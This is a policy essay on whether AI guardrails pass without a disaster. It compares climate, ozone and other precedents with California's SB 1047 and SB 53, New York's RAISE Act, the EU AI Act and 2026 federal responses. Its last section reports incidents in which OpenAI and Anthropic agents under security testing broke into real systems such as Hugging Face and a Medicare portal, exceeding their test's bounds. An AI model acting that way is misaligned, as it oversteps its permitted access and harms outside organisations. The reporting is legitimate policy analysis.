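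Voters of the two parties were close as well in 1990. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 to score each person's overall worry about six environmental problems, including global warming, from 0 to 18. With age, income and other traits held constant, liberal Democrats scored about one point higher than conservative Republicans in 1990, two points higher in 2000, and four and a half points higher in 2010. Members of Congress, however, had always split by party on environmental votes. On AI now, too, voters agree across party lines while politicians are divided.

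In 1998, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Pew found the same one-point gap between the parties on worry about AI in 2025. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) followed the Gallup question through the next decade. The table gives the percentage who said the effects had begun, with gaps calculated before rounding.

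| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| 2002 | 57 | 47 | 10 |
| 2003 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| 2004 | 57 | 42 | 15 |
| 2005 | 64 | 41 | 22 |
| 2006 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 33 |
| 2009 | 68 | 32 | 36 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |

Until 2008 the gap grew mainly because Democrats became more convinced. Their share rose by 15 points, while the Republican share fell by seven. The Republican share fell another 13 points in the next two years and has hardly changed since. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* put it at 28% in March 2026, compared with 82% for Democrats.

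McCright and Dunlap trace the split to an organised campaign. In the early 1990s, conservative foundations and think tanks, along with fossil fuel companies, began to dispute the science because they saw international environmental agreements as a threat to free markets. Reporters who wanted to present both sides gave a few dissenting scientists far more attention than their standing justified. The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 took up the same arguments, and then their voters did too.

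The polls are consistent with voters following their leaders. Among Democrats who said they understood global warming very well, 79% thought its effects had begun, compared with 62% of other Democrats. Republicans who said they understood it very well were less likely than other Republicans to think so, at 37% compared with 44%. People who follow an issue closely also hear more from their own side's politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found a similar pattern among conservatives. Their doubts about climate change grew with exposure to the news, but their doubts about evolution did not.

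Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on the role of Democrats. They combined nearly 200 polls with a computer analysis of news coverage and found that Republican scepticism moved with messages from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. On this account, Republicans became more sceptical partly because prominent Democrats kept telling them to worry. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to test whether party cues could cause such a change. Such an experiment can show that cues move opinion, but not how much of a twenty-year trend they explain.

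Guber thinks Al Gore's campaign may have helped to provoke the opposition, but the yearly figures only partly support this. Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in May 2006, and Republican belief was slightly higher in 2007 than in 2006. It fell steeply after 2008, when Barack Obama took office and Democrats in Congress tried to limit carbon emissions during a recession. Republicans may have reacted less to Gore's warning than to the prospect of a costly Democratic law.

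If McCright and Dunlap are right, the coalition for AI guardrails should worry about industry spending to convince Republicans that the risk is invented. If Merkley and Stecula are right, it should also worry that its own Democrats could provoke a Republican backlash. John Hickenlooper's plan to make AI safety one of his party's three priorities could produce both a law and that backlash.

Climate policy also shows that when one party passes a law alone, the other can later cut it back. In 2022 Democrats enacted large subsidies for clean energy without any Republican votes. In July 2025 Republicans cut many of them in the One Big Beautiful Bill, from which senators had just removed the AI moratorium. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans now want more federal climate policy.

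### The dangers nobody remembers

The table below sorts these cases and the disasters by whether serious harm came first and whether new binding rules on the danger followed. It counts treaties as laws and covers climate policy only up to 2010.

| | New law | No new law, or very little |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm first** | Elixir Sulfanilamide; thalidomide; Three Mile Island; Chernobyl; Exxon Valdez | jake; Equifax; East Palestine; COVID-19 |
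| **No serious harm first** | ozone; modified food in Europe | recombinant DNA; climate change in the United States |

Five of the nine cases with a disaster (top row) led to a law, or 56%, compared with two of the four without one (bottom row), or 50%. If we take these figures at face value, a disaster makes almost no difference to whether a law passes. The popular belief that regulation follows disasters comes from the famous cases in the top left box, which includes only disasters that led to laws.

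This result is uncertain because it depends on how a few doubtful cases are classified. Three Mile Island is in the top row only because its clean-up was expensive, and thalidomide did most of its harm outside the United States. If both move down a row, laws follow three of seven disasters (43%) and four of six quiet periods (67%), so disasters seem to make laws less likely.

The larger problem is missing cases. Many feared technologies have probably hurt nobody, led to no law and never been written about by historians. Adding 40 of those would cut the bottom row from two in four to two in 44, or about 5%, and a disaster would again look very important. But people also forget disasters that changed nothing, as most Americans have forgotten jake. Adding 20 of those would cut the top row from five in nine to five in 29, or 17%.

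Successful prevention is especially easy to forget because there is no disaster to remember. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. It is also hard to tell whether a law prevented a catastrophe or addressed an imaginary danger, since no catastrophe happens in either case. Recombinant DNA research may have been safe because the early precautions worked, or because it was never very dangerous. Later experiments, done under lighter rules, suggest that it was safe mainly because the danger was low.

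*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI policy has a similar bias. If legislators act only on harm that has already occurred, they will neglect risks without a precedent. The space shuttle Challenger's nine safe flights helped engineers discount the warnings before it broke apart in 1986. The paper also says that tobacco and fossil fuel producers used calls for more research to delay regulation. With recombinant DNA, however, more research did show that the fears were exaggerated.

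They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and disclose. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, similarly want legislators to treat simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, alongside observed harm. The ozone case supports both proposals, because decades of routine measurements in Antarctica gave governments evidence to act on before anyone could count extra cancers.

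### Quiet years

Ozone and climate change offer the best comparison for seeing why one coalition lasted and another broke up. Both concerned invisible gases and future harm, both depended on scientists' forecasts, and both reached Republican presidents within a few years of each other. The most obvious difference was cost. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared published estimates for the United States, in which the Montreal Protocol would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, while the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would cost $325 billion and bring benefits of $12 billion. The Kyoto figures come from one economic model and ignore benefits to other countries, but they help explain why the Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. China was among the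 exempt countries, and opponents of AI guardrails now raise the same objection.

The number of companies mattered too. A handful of chemical firms made most CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supported whole regions and their members of Congress, and oil companies could not expect to profit from replacements for oil in the same way. Europeans could refuse genetically modified food without giving up much because ordinary soya was still on sale.

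Standing institutions helped supporters of rules through the quiet years. In different cases, a statute let them sue, an approval process forced a new decision, or a committee could loosen a rule without abolishing it. But these institutions weren't enough by themselves. American voters polarised over climate change even though diplomats have met almost every year since 1995 under the climate convention.

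Legislators of both parties lost interest in a recombinant DNA law because scientists lowered their estimate of the danger. On climate change, Republican leaders turned against the scientists even as the scientists became more certain. If support for AI guardrails fell in both parties, that could therefore mean the danger was smaller than people feared. If it fell only among Republicans, while researchers' findings stayed the same, the decline would look much more like the climate case.

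Four cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most, because there are five possible explanations (costs, the number of producers, institutions, scientific agreement and party leaders) and several changed at once. Europe in the 1990s also had different parties and a different legal system. The cases show that a law can pass without a disaster and that near-agreement between the parties can disappear within ten years, but not how likely either is.

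The cases of CFCs and fossil fuels suggest that some AI guardrails may have better prospects than others. A duty to test the most advanced models resembles a limit on CFCs, because only a few companies develop those models and one of them, Anthropic, already backs regulation. Rules on how every employer, hospital and bank may use AI would reach as far into the economy as limits on fossil fuels do, and would give far more businesses a reason to fund opposition.

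## Which AI guardrails have passed without a disaster?

Legislatures have passed several AI guardrails without a disaster, including some for the few companies that build the most advanced models. California and New York require those companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws are weaker than bills the states' legislators had passed, because Democratic governors would not accept the stricter versions. Congress has made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and the European Union has gone further than any American government.

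### Rules for models that nobody had built

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which covered companies that spent $100 million to train an AI model or $10 million to modify one (CalMatters, 2024). When the legislature voted that August, no model had reached the $100 million threshold, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. No incident had prompted the bill. Its supporters relied on warnings from researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

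The bill would have required developers to test whether a model could enable a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. It would also have required a yearly outside audit and a way to shut the model down. According to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence.

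SB 1047 divided Democrats. The state Senate first passed it by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly by 48 to 15. Democrats held 62 of the Assembly's 80 seats, so at least 14 did not vote for it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called it ill-informed, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. At least one Republican, Assemblymember Devon Mathis, spoke up for the bill because he wanted Big Tech to follow "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something".

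Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He appointed a group of experts to advise him.

### What California gave up

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach".

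| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | those that spend over $100 million to train a model | those that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train one; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before release | test for dangerous abilities; do not release if the risk is unreasonable | publish a report on the model, with a summary of any risk assessments |
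| Shutdown | must be able to turn the model off | no duty |
| Outside audits | every year | no duty |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | a new Board of Frontier Models | the attorney general and the state's emergency services office |

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but does not specify how safe a model must be. This gives the state something to enforce, but it also encourages vague promises, which are harder to break. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations. Since there is no auditor, those employees may be the state's best chance of learning about a false statement.

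Some of the concessions came late. The July 2025 version of the bill required yearly outside audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. By September, to meet opponents' objections, Wiener had dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. One change made the law broader. In July, a risk counted as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

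The remaining duties are a small burden on the companies. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as writing into law commitments that several of them had already made. Anthropic and the Service Employees International Union supported the bill, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it.

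Even so, SB 53 lost most of its Republican support. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, with all ten Republican senators voting for it, according to the roll call in California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). But CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the bill at that stage included only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. The disclosure duties came later. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the Senate's final vote as 29 to 8. If all eight opponents were Republicans, at most two of the ten still supported it.

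Four of the 20 Republicans in the Assembly voted for SB 53, which passed its final vote there 59 to 7. This count comes from matching the names in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) with a party-line vote in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). Most of the other 16 did not vote. A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly however many members take part, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but is harder to use in a campaign ad. SB 53 passed the law test, but it got only weak Republican support in the Assembly, where the count is clearest.

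### New York's stricter version

New York Republicans were more willing to support a strict bill, the RAISE Act, which no incident had prompted either. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it, and it passed in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1 in the state Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican assembly members voted for it.

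The bill required large developers to have safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It also banned them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, to veto or weaken it. She signed it in December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only once legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and created an office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

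MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, thought that similar laws in two large states could help both withstand federal preemption. The similarity also weakens the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state rules. Hochul's amendments may therefore have made the law less vulnerable to federal preemption, as well as weaker.

### A crime with victims

The federal Take It Down Act, which had much broader support, began with an incident in Texas. In October 2023 a classmate of 14-year-old Elliston Berry used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and other girls and shared them online. Some of the pictures stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill in the Senate, which passed it without a recorded vote in February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, with only the Republicans Thomas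 Massie and Eric Burlison opposed. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and President Trump signed it in May.

The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that people could use false requests to censor lawful material, because a site with only 48 hours to decide will usually delete the material before checking the request. Massie also feared that the act would be abused.

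Less than four weeks after passing the Take It Down Act, the House passed the tax package containing the moratorium on state AI laws. Most House Republicans voted for both bills, and Cruz later led the fight for the moratorium in the Senate. They could support both because the Take It Down Act imposes no duties on AI developers. It punishes people who post the images and puts duties on the sites that host them. Meta, Google and Snap supported it. The near-unanimous vote is good evidence that Congress will act for identifiable victims without waiting for a disaster, but weak evidence that it would impose duties on AI developers.

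### Europe without the two parties

The EU's AI Act shows that legislators outside the US two-party system can pass AI guardrails without a disaster. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The main centre-right and centre-left groups both supported it.

The act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, must show that their systems meet the act's standards before selling them, though most can assess their own systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines for the banned uses can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

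No single incident led to the act, although Europe had seen smaller harms from automated decisions. In the Netherlands, tax officials who relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations, after ChatGPT's release. France, Germany and Italy tried to soften those rules in late 2023, partly to protect European developers.

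In November 2025, after the law had passed, the Commission proposed postponing the act's main requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, because the technical standards were not ready and companies complained about the burden. European support for strict rules can evidently weaken too, even without a two-party split.

### Is disclosure the most that a coalition can get?

These cases suggest that when AI has not caused serious harm, a coalition can pass disclosure rules but not liability or licensing rules (licensing requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model).

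| Measure | Identifiable victims beforehand | Strongest duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | no | testing, shutdown, liability | passed, then vetoed |
| SB 53 | no | disclosure, incident reports | law |
| RAISE Act, first version | no | ban on unreasonably risky releases | passed, then weakened |
| RAISE Act, final version | no | disclosure, incident reports | law |
| Take It Down Act | yes | criminal penalties, removal within 48 hours | law |
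| EU AI Act | some, from simpler systems | bans, testing, checks before sale | law |

The idea fits the American laws on catastrophic risk, but it is wrong about why they are weak. Legislators in both states passed stricter duties, but the governors, both from the party that is keener on regulation, stopped them. A governor has to answer for a state's whole economy, and companies can lobby one person more easily than a legislature. Winning over a few more Republicans would not have saved SB 1047 unless the coalition had the votes and the will to override Newsom's veto.

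Lawmakers have also made some progress on liability. In 2025 California passed AB 316, which stops companies that develop or use AI from escaping a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted autonomously. It removes a defence but creates no new duty, so it is a much smaller step than SB 1047. The European Commission dropped plans for a separate AI liability directive in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, but a 2024 law on defective products already covered software, including AI.

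Licensing has the weakest record. Even the EU does not require developers to get official approval before they release a general-purpose model.

Strict AI laws seem easier to pass when there are already victims. The Take It Down Act carries prison sentences, and California's SB 243, which followed lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, lets people harmed by a violation sue the operator of a companion chatbot. But these laws also faced weaker opposition than SB 1047 did, since there is no lobby for people who post fake nude images of schoolgirls. There are too few cases to separate the effect of victims from that of weaker opposition.

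### What Washington offered in June 2026

The main bipartisan proposal in the House would have made the states' disclosure rules federal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, with Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters. No disaster prompted the draft. Obernolte cited the technology's rapid advance, and Trahan cited threats to security, safety and jobs.

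The draft borrowed much from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the definition of a catastrophe. It would have required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it provided for audits, which California had dropped. According to Roll Call, the penalties could reach $1 million a day. At that rate, a violation lasting a year could cost a company with $500 million in revenue $365 million, or 73% of its annual revenue. California's $1 million fine for a single violation would be 0.2%.

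In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

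Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum, leaving states unable to respond to new dangers. His group ran ads against preemption in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, though industry, civil society and labour groups all had objections.

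Carson's argument is strong because three years is a long time when developers replace their models every few months. But the time limit does help the states. If preemption lapses automatically, its supporters have to win another vote to renew it, and 41 senators could stop them. Under a permanent ban, the states' defenders would have to win a vote to repeal it.

Days before the draft came out, Trump signed a milder executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, with a focus on cybersecurity. Companies can decline these reviews, so the order created no guardrail in the sense of a legal duty. But it did show that a president who opposed most regulation saw some reason for the government to examine these models before release.

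### How much evidence is enough?

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 started an argument about what legislators need to know before they regulate. His best point was that a badly aimed rule can be worse than none, because it imposes costs and also makes people feel safe. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. It also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

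Senator Scott Wiener replied, according to his office, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. His description nearly fits SB 53, but it plays down SB 1047's liability provisions and limits on release. SB 53 also identifies models by the computing power used to train them. Newsom had criticised that kind of threshold, but he probably minded it less once the duties attached to it were lighter. Legislators conceded his point about small models by noting in SB 53 that such models may need further laws.

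*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by experts Newsom had appointed, argued that policy should rest on evidence but that legislators did not have to wait for harm to get it. Developers already hold much of that evidence, so the report recommended disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. SB 53 adopted most of these recommendations but did not require outside assessment, so the state still depends heavily on what companies choose to measure.

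Casper and his co-authors went further and argued that if legislators demand proof of harm before requiring companies to disclose anything, the companies can keep that proof to themselves. One objection is that this reasoning could justify rules against any danger someone can imagine.

Neither side can easily win an argument over whether a guardrail is worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs eight companies $5 million a year each, or $40 million in total. If it guards against an incident that would do $1 billion in damage, it breaks even by lowering the yearly chance of that incident by 4 percentage points (40 million ÷ 1 billion). If the incident would do $100 billion in damage, 0.04 points are enough. Nobody can measure a change that small in advance, so demanding proof would block even a worthwhile rule. But an advocate can justify almost any cost by assuming a larger catastrophe. Cheap disclosure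 rules are easier to defend than expensive limits because they need much less benefit to be worthwhile.

Supporters of "radical optionality" want governments to build their capacity now and postpone most restrictions on AI. Governments would hire experts, collect information from developers and prepare emergency powers. This capacity would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous. But an office that can only study AI would have to ask Congress for the legal authority to act during a crisis, when the parties might already be blaming each other. Nuclear regulators could act after Three Mile Island because they already had legal authority as well as expertise.

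Advocates of light regulation doubt that modest early rules stay modest. They argue that legislators cannot foresee how a new technology will develop, that large companies can absorb compliance costs that would ruin a newcomer, and that delay deprives people of benefits such as new medicines. The biologists who overstated the dangers of recombinant DNA are a fair precedent for this view. SB 53 largely avoids burdening newcomers because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger against rules like Europe's, which cover many smaller firms, and against SB 1047's liability for harm that a developer might have struggled to predict.

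California will publish its first yearly summary of AI safety incidents in or after January 2027. According to the law's text in AGORA, the individual reports are confidential, and a model that escapes its developer's control generally doesn't count as an incident unless it injures someone. The two sides may therefore read a low count very differently, since it could mean that the models are safe or that the law leaves out most near misses.

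## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change the politics?

The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations, changed what politicians did more than what voters thought. Most voters already wanted rules. By September, senators of both parties were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, and the president, who had called AI's dangers a hoax, signed a safety accord with AI companies. But the accord is voluntary, the Senate talks stalled, and by 5 December Congress had passed no new guardrail. The break-ins also weren't the only cause of September's activity, because several employees of AI companies publicly warned of catastrophe that month.

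### Break-ins without casualties

In mid-July Hugging Face reported a security incident. On 21 July OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused it during a test of their hacking skills, according to *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026). *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) explains that OpenAI had meant to keep the test off the internet. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that at least 1,200 agents took part and had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May. It also reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. Cross's figures come from a small news site, and the share of systems rebuilt especially needs confirmation.

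OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It covers the safeguards on internal tests and misalignment in training, in which models learn to pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation the same day.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

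In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, and none came near the threshold for serious harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face probably lost the most. Investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023, so $1 billion in damage would be about 22% of that value. Rebuilding a third of its computer systems would almost certainly cost far less than $1 billion.

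It is harder to judge whether they were near misses, because that depends on whether they could have caused serious harm. The Hugging Face incident is the strongest candidate. Developers around the world download models from the site, so an attacker who tampered with those files could have spread the damage to many other companies. The Medicare breach could have exposed private health information, but it is less obvious how that would have killed people or cost $1 billion. The Claude cases are the weakest evidence of what might have happened, because the same behaviour could have been harmless or very dangerous with a different target.

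The incidents were also poor focusing events because the public learned about them late or in pieces. Hugging Face reported a break-in, OpenAI said a week later whose models were responsible, and the detailed findings followed five weeks after that. Australians learned of the Medicare breach about three months late.

### From a Senate draft to a voluntary accord

The table lists the main federal responses and proposals from September to early December.

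| Date in 2026 | Response | Legally binding? | Support from both parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Reuters reports the terms of a Senate draft on the most advanced models | it would be, if enacted | yes, among the negotiators |
| 15 September | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on a federal testing programme | it would be, if enacted | yes |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign an accord on safety controls and audits | no | Congress did not vote on it |
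| 19 November | Hickenlooper proposes a select committee on AI | no | Democratic proposal |
| After the election | Van Hollen proposes mandatory independent evaluation | it would be, if enacted | Democratic plan that calls for bipartisan bills |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines for safety teams and auditors | no | Congress did not vote on them |

The Senate draft was the most ambitious. According to Stan, developers would have had to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar led the talks, but they had neither published a text nor settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests.

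The draft lost momentum quickly. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut". By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that the senators had no bipartisan agreement yet and that his committee could take up a bill only after the election.

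Several obstacles were visible in mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach, as well as overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution that would get a vote. Republican senators barely discussed AI at their weekly policy lunch, although the president had called its dangers a hoax the day before. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could "self-regulate" and planned no action before a six-week recess.

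Congress had more bipartisan bills than it had the time or will to consider. Hawley and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The incidents mostly revived earlier proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill in September 2025, Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft in June 2026, and Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill from the previous Congress.

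Having proposals ready did not settle the old disagreements over federal preemption of state laws and over who should do the testing, although it is supposed to help when a policy window opens. The Exxon Valdez spill had helped settle a similar dispute over state laws, but the Hugging Face break-in did not clearly show how to resolve either disagreement.

### What the companies promised

Trump acted faster than Congress but asked for less. Fifteen days after his post dismissing guardrails, he signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and company board oversight among the accord's terms. The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence".

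The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. The hacking promise directly addresses the summer's break-ins and is some of the best evidence that they influenced federal policy, since a general fear of superintelligence would not by itself explain it.

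The accord is not a guardrail, because it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little unfair, since the accord also promises outside audits, which California had dropped from SB 53. But a company that hires its own auditor has some power over what the auditor examines, and a voluntary accord gives the public no right to see the results.

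Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. This schedule is workable if the auditors spend January preparing, but nobody can yet tell how demanding the audits will be.

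The accord could lead to law or take its place. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. But companies can now tell Congress that they already have controls and auditors. The accord did not cause the Senate talks to stall, though, since Semafor reported the standstill early on 29 September, before the signing.

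After the election, most of the new proposals came from Democrats. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the party was turning its attention to AI's worst dangers. From January, Democrats can arrange hearings and votes more easily, but they will still need Republican support to pass a law.

It is too early to say that the incidents will produce no law. By 5 December, 137 days had passed since OpenAI acknowledged its models' role. Congress and Kennedy took 87 days to enact a drug law after the thalidomide story, but the oil law came 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill.

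### Before and after, in the polls

Voters' answers to questions about the pace of AI hardly changed. In the winter and spring of 2026, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) each reported that a majority thought AI was moving too fast. Pew also found a majority in February. After the summer's incidents, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported the same finding from an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September. The wording varied slightly between polls.

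| When | Poll | Said AI was moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Fox News, registered voters | 60% |
| February | Pew, adults | 63% |
| May | Economist/YouGov, adults | 71% |
| Late September | AP-NORC, adults | 64% |

Comparing the Fox News poll with AP-NORC's shows a four-point rise in worry, while starting from YouGov's poll shows a seven-point fall. The choice of pollster makes more difference than anything that happened in July. Pew and AP-NORC are probably the best match, and they differ by one point. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, so even if Pew's figure were exact, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about two points to a rise of about four. The incidents may have raised concern slightly, but these polls rule out a large jump between February and September.

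The comparison by party is weaker still. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The earlier Fox News poll also found Democrats more likely than Republicans to think so, but no pollster appears to have published both parties' answers to the same question from before and after the incidents. Annenberg repeated its questions, but its second survey ran in June and July, too early to measure the effect of the whole summer. The five-point rise in the share of Republicans who said the government had done too little therefore can't be credited to the incidents.

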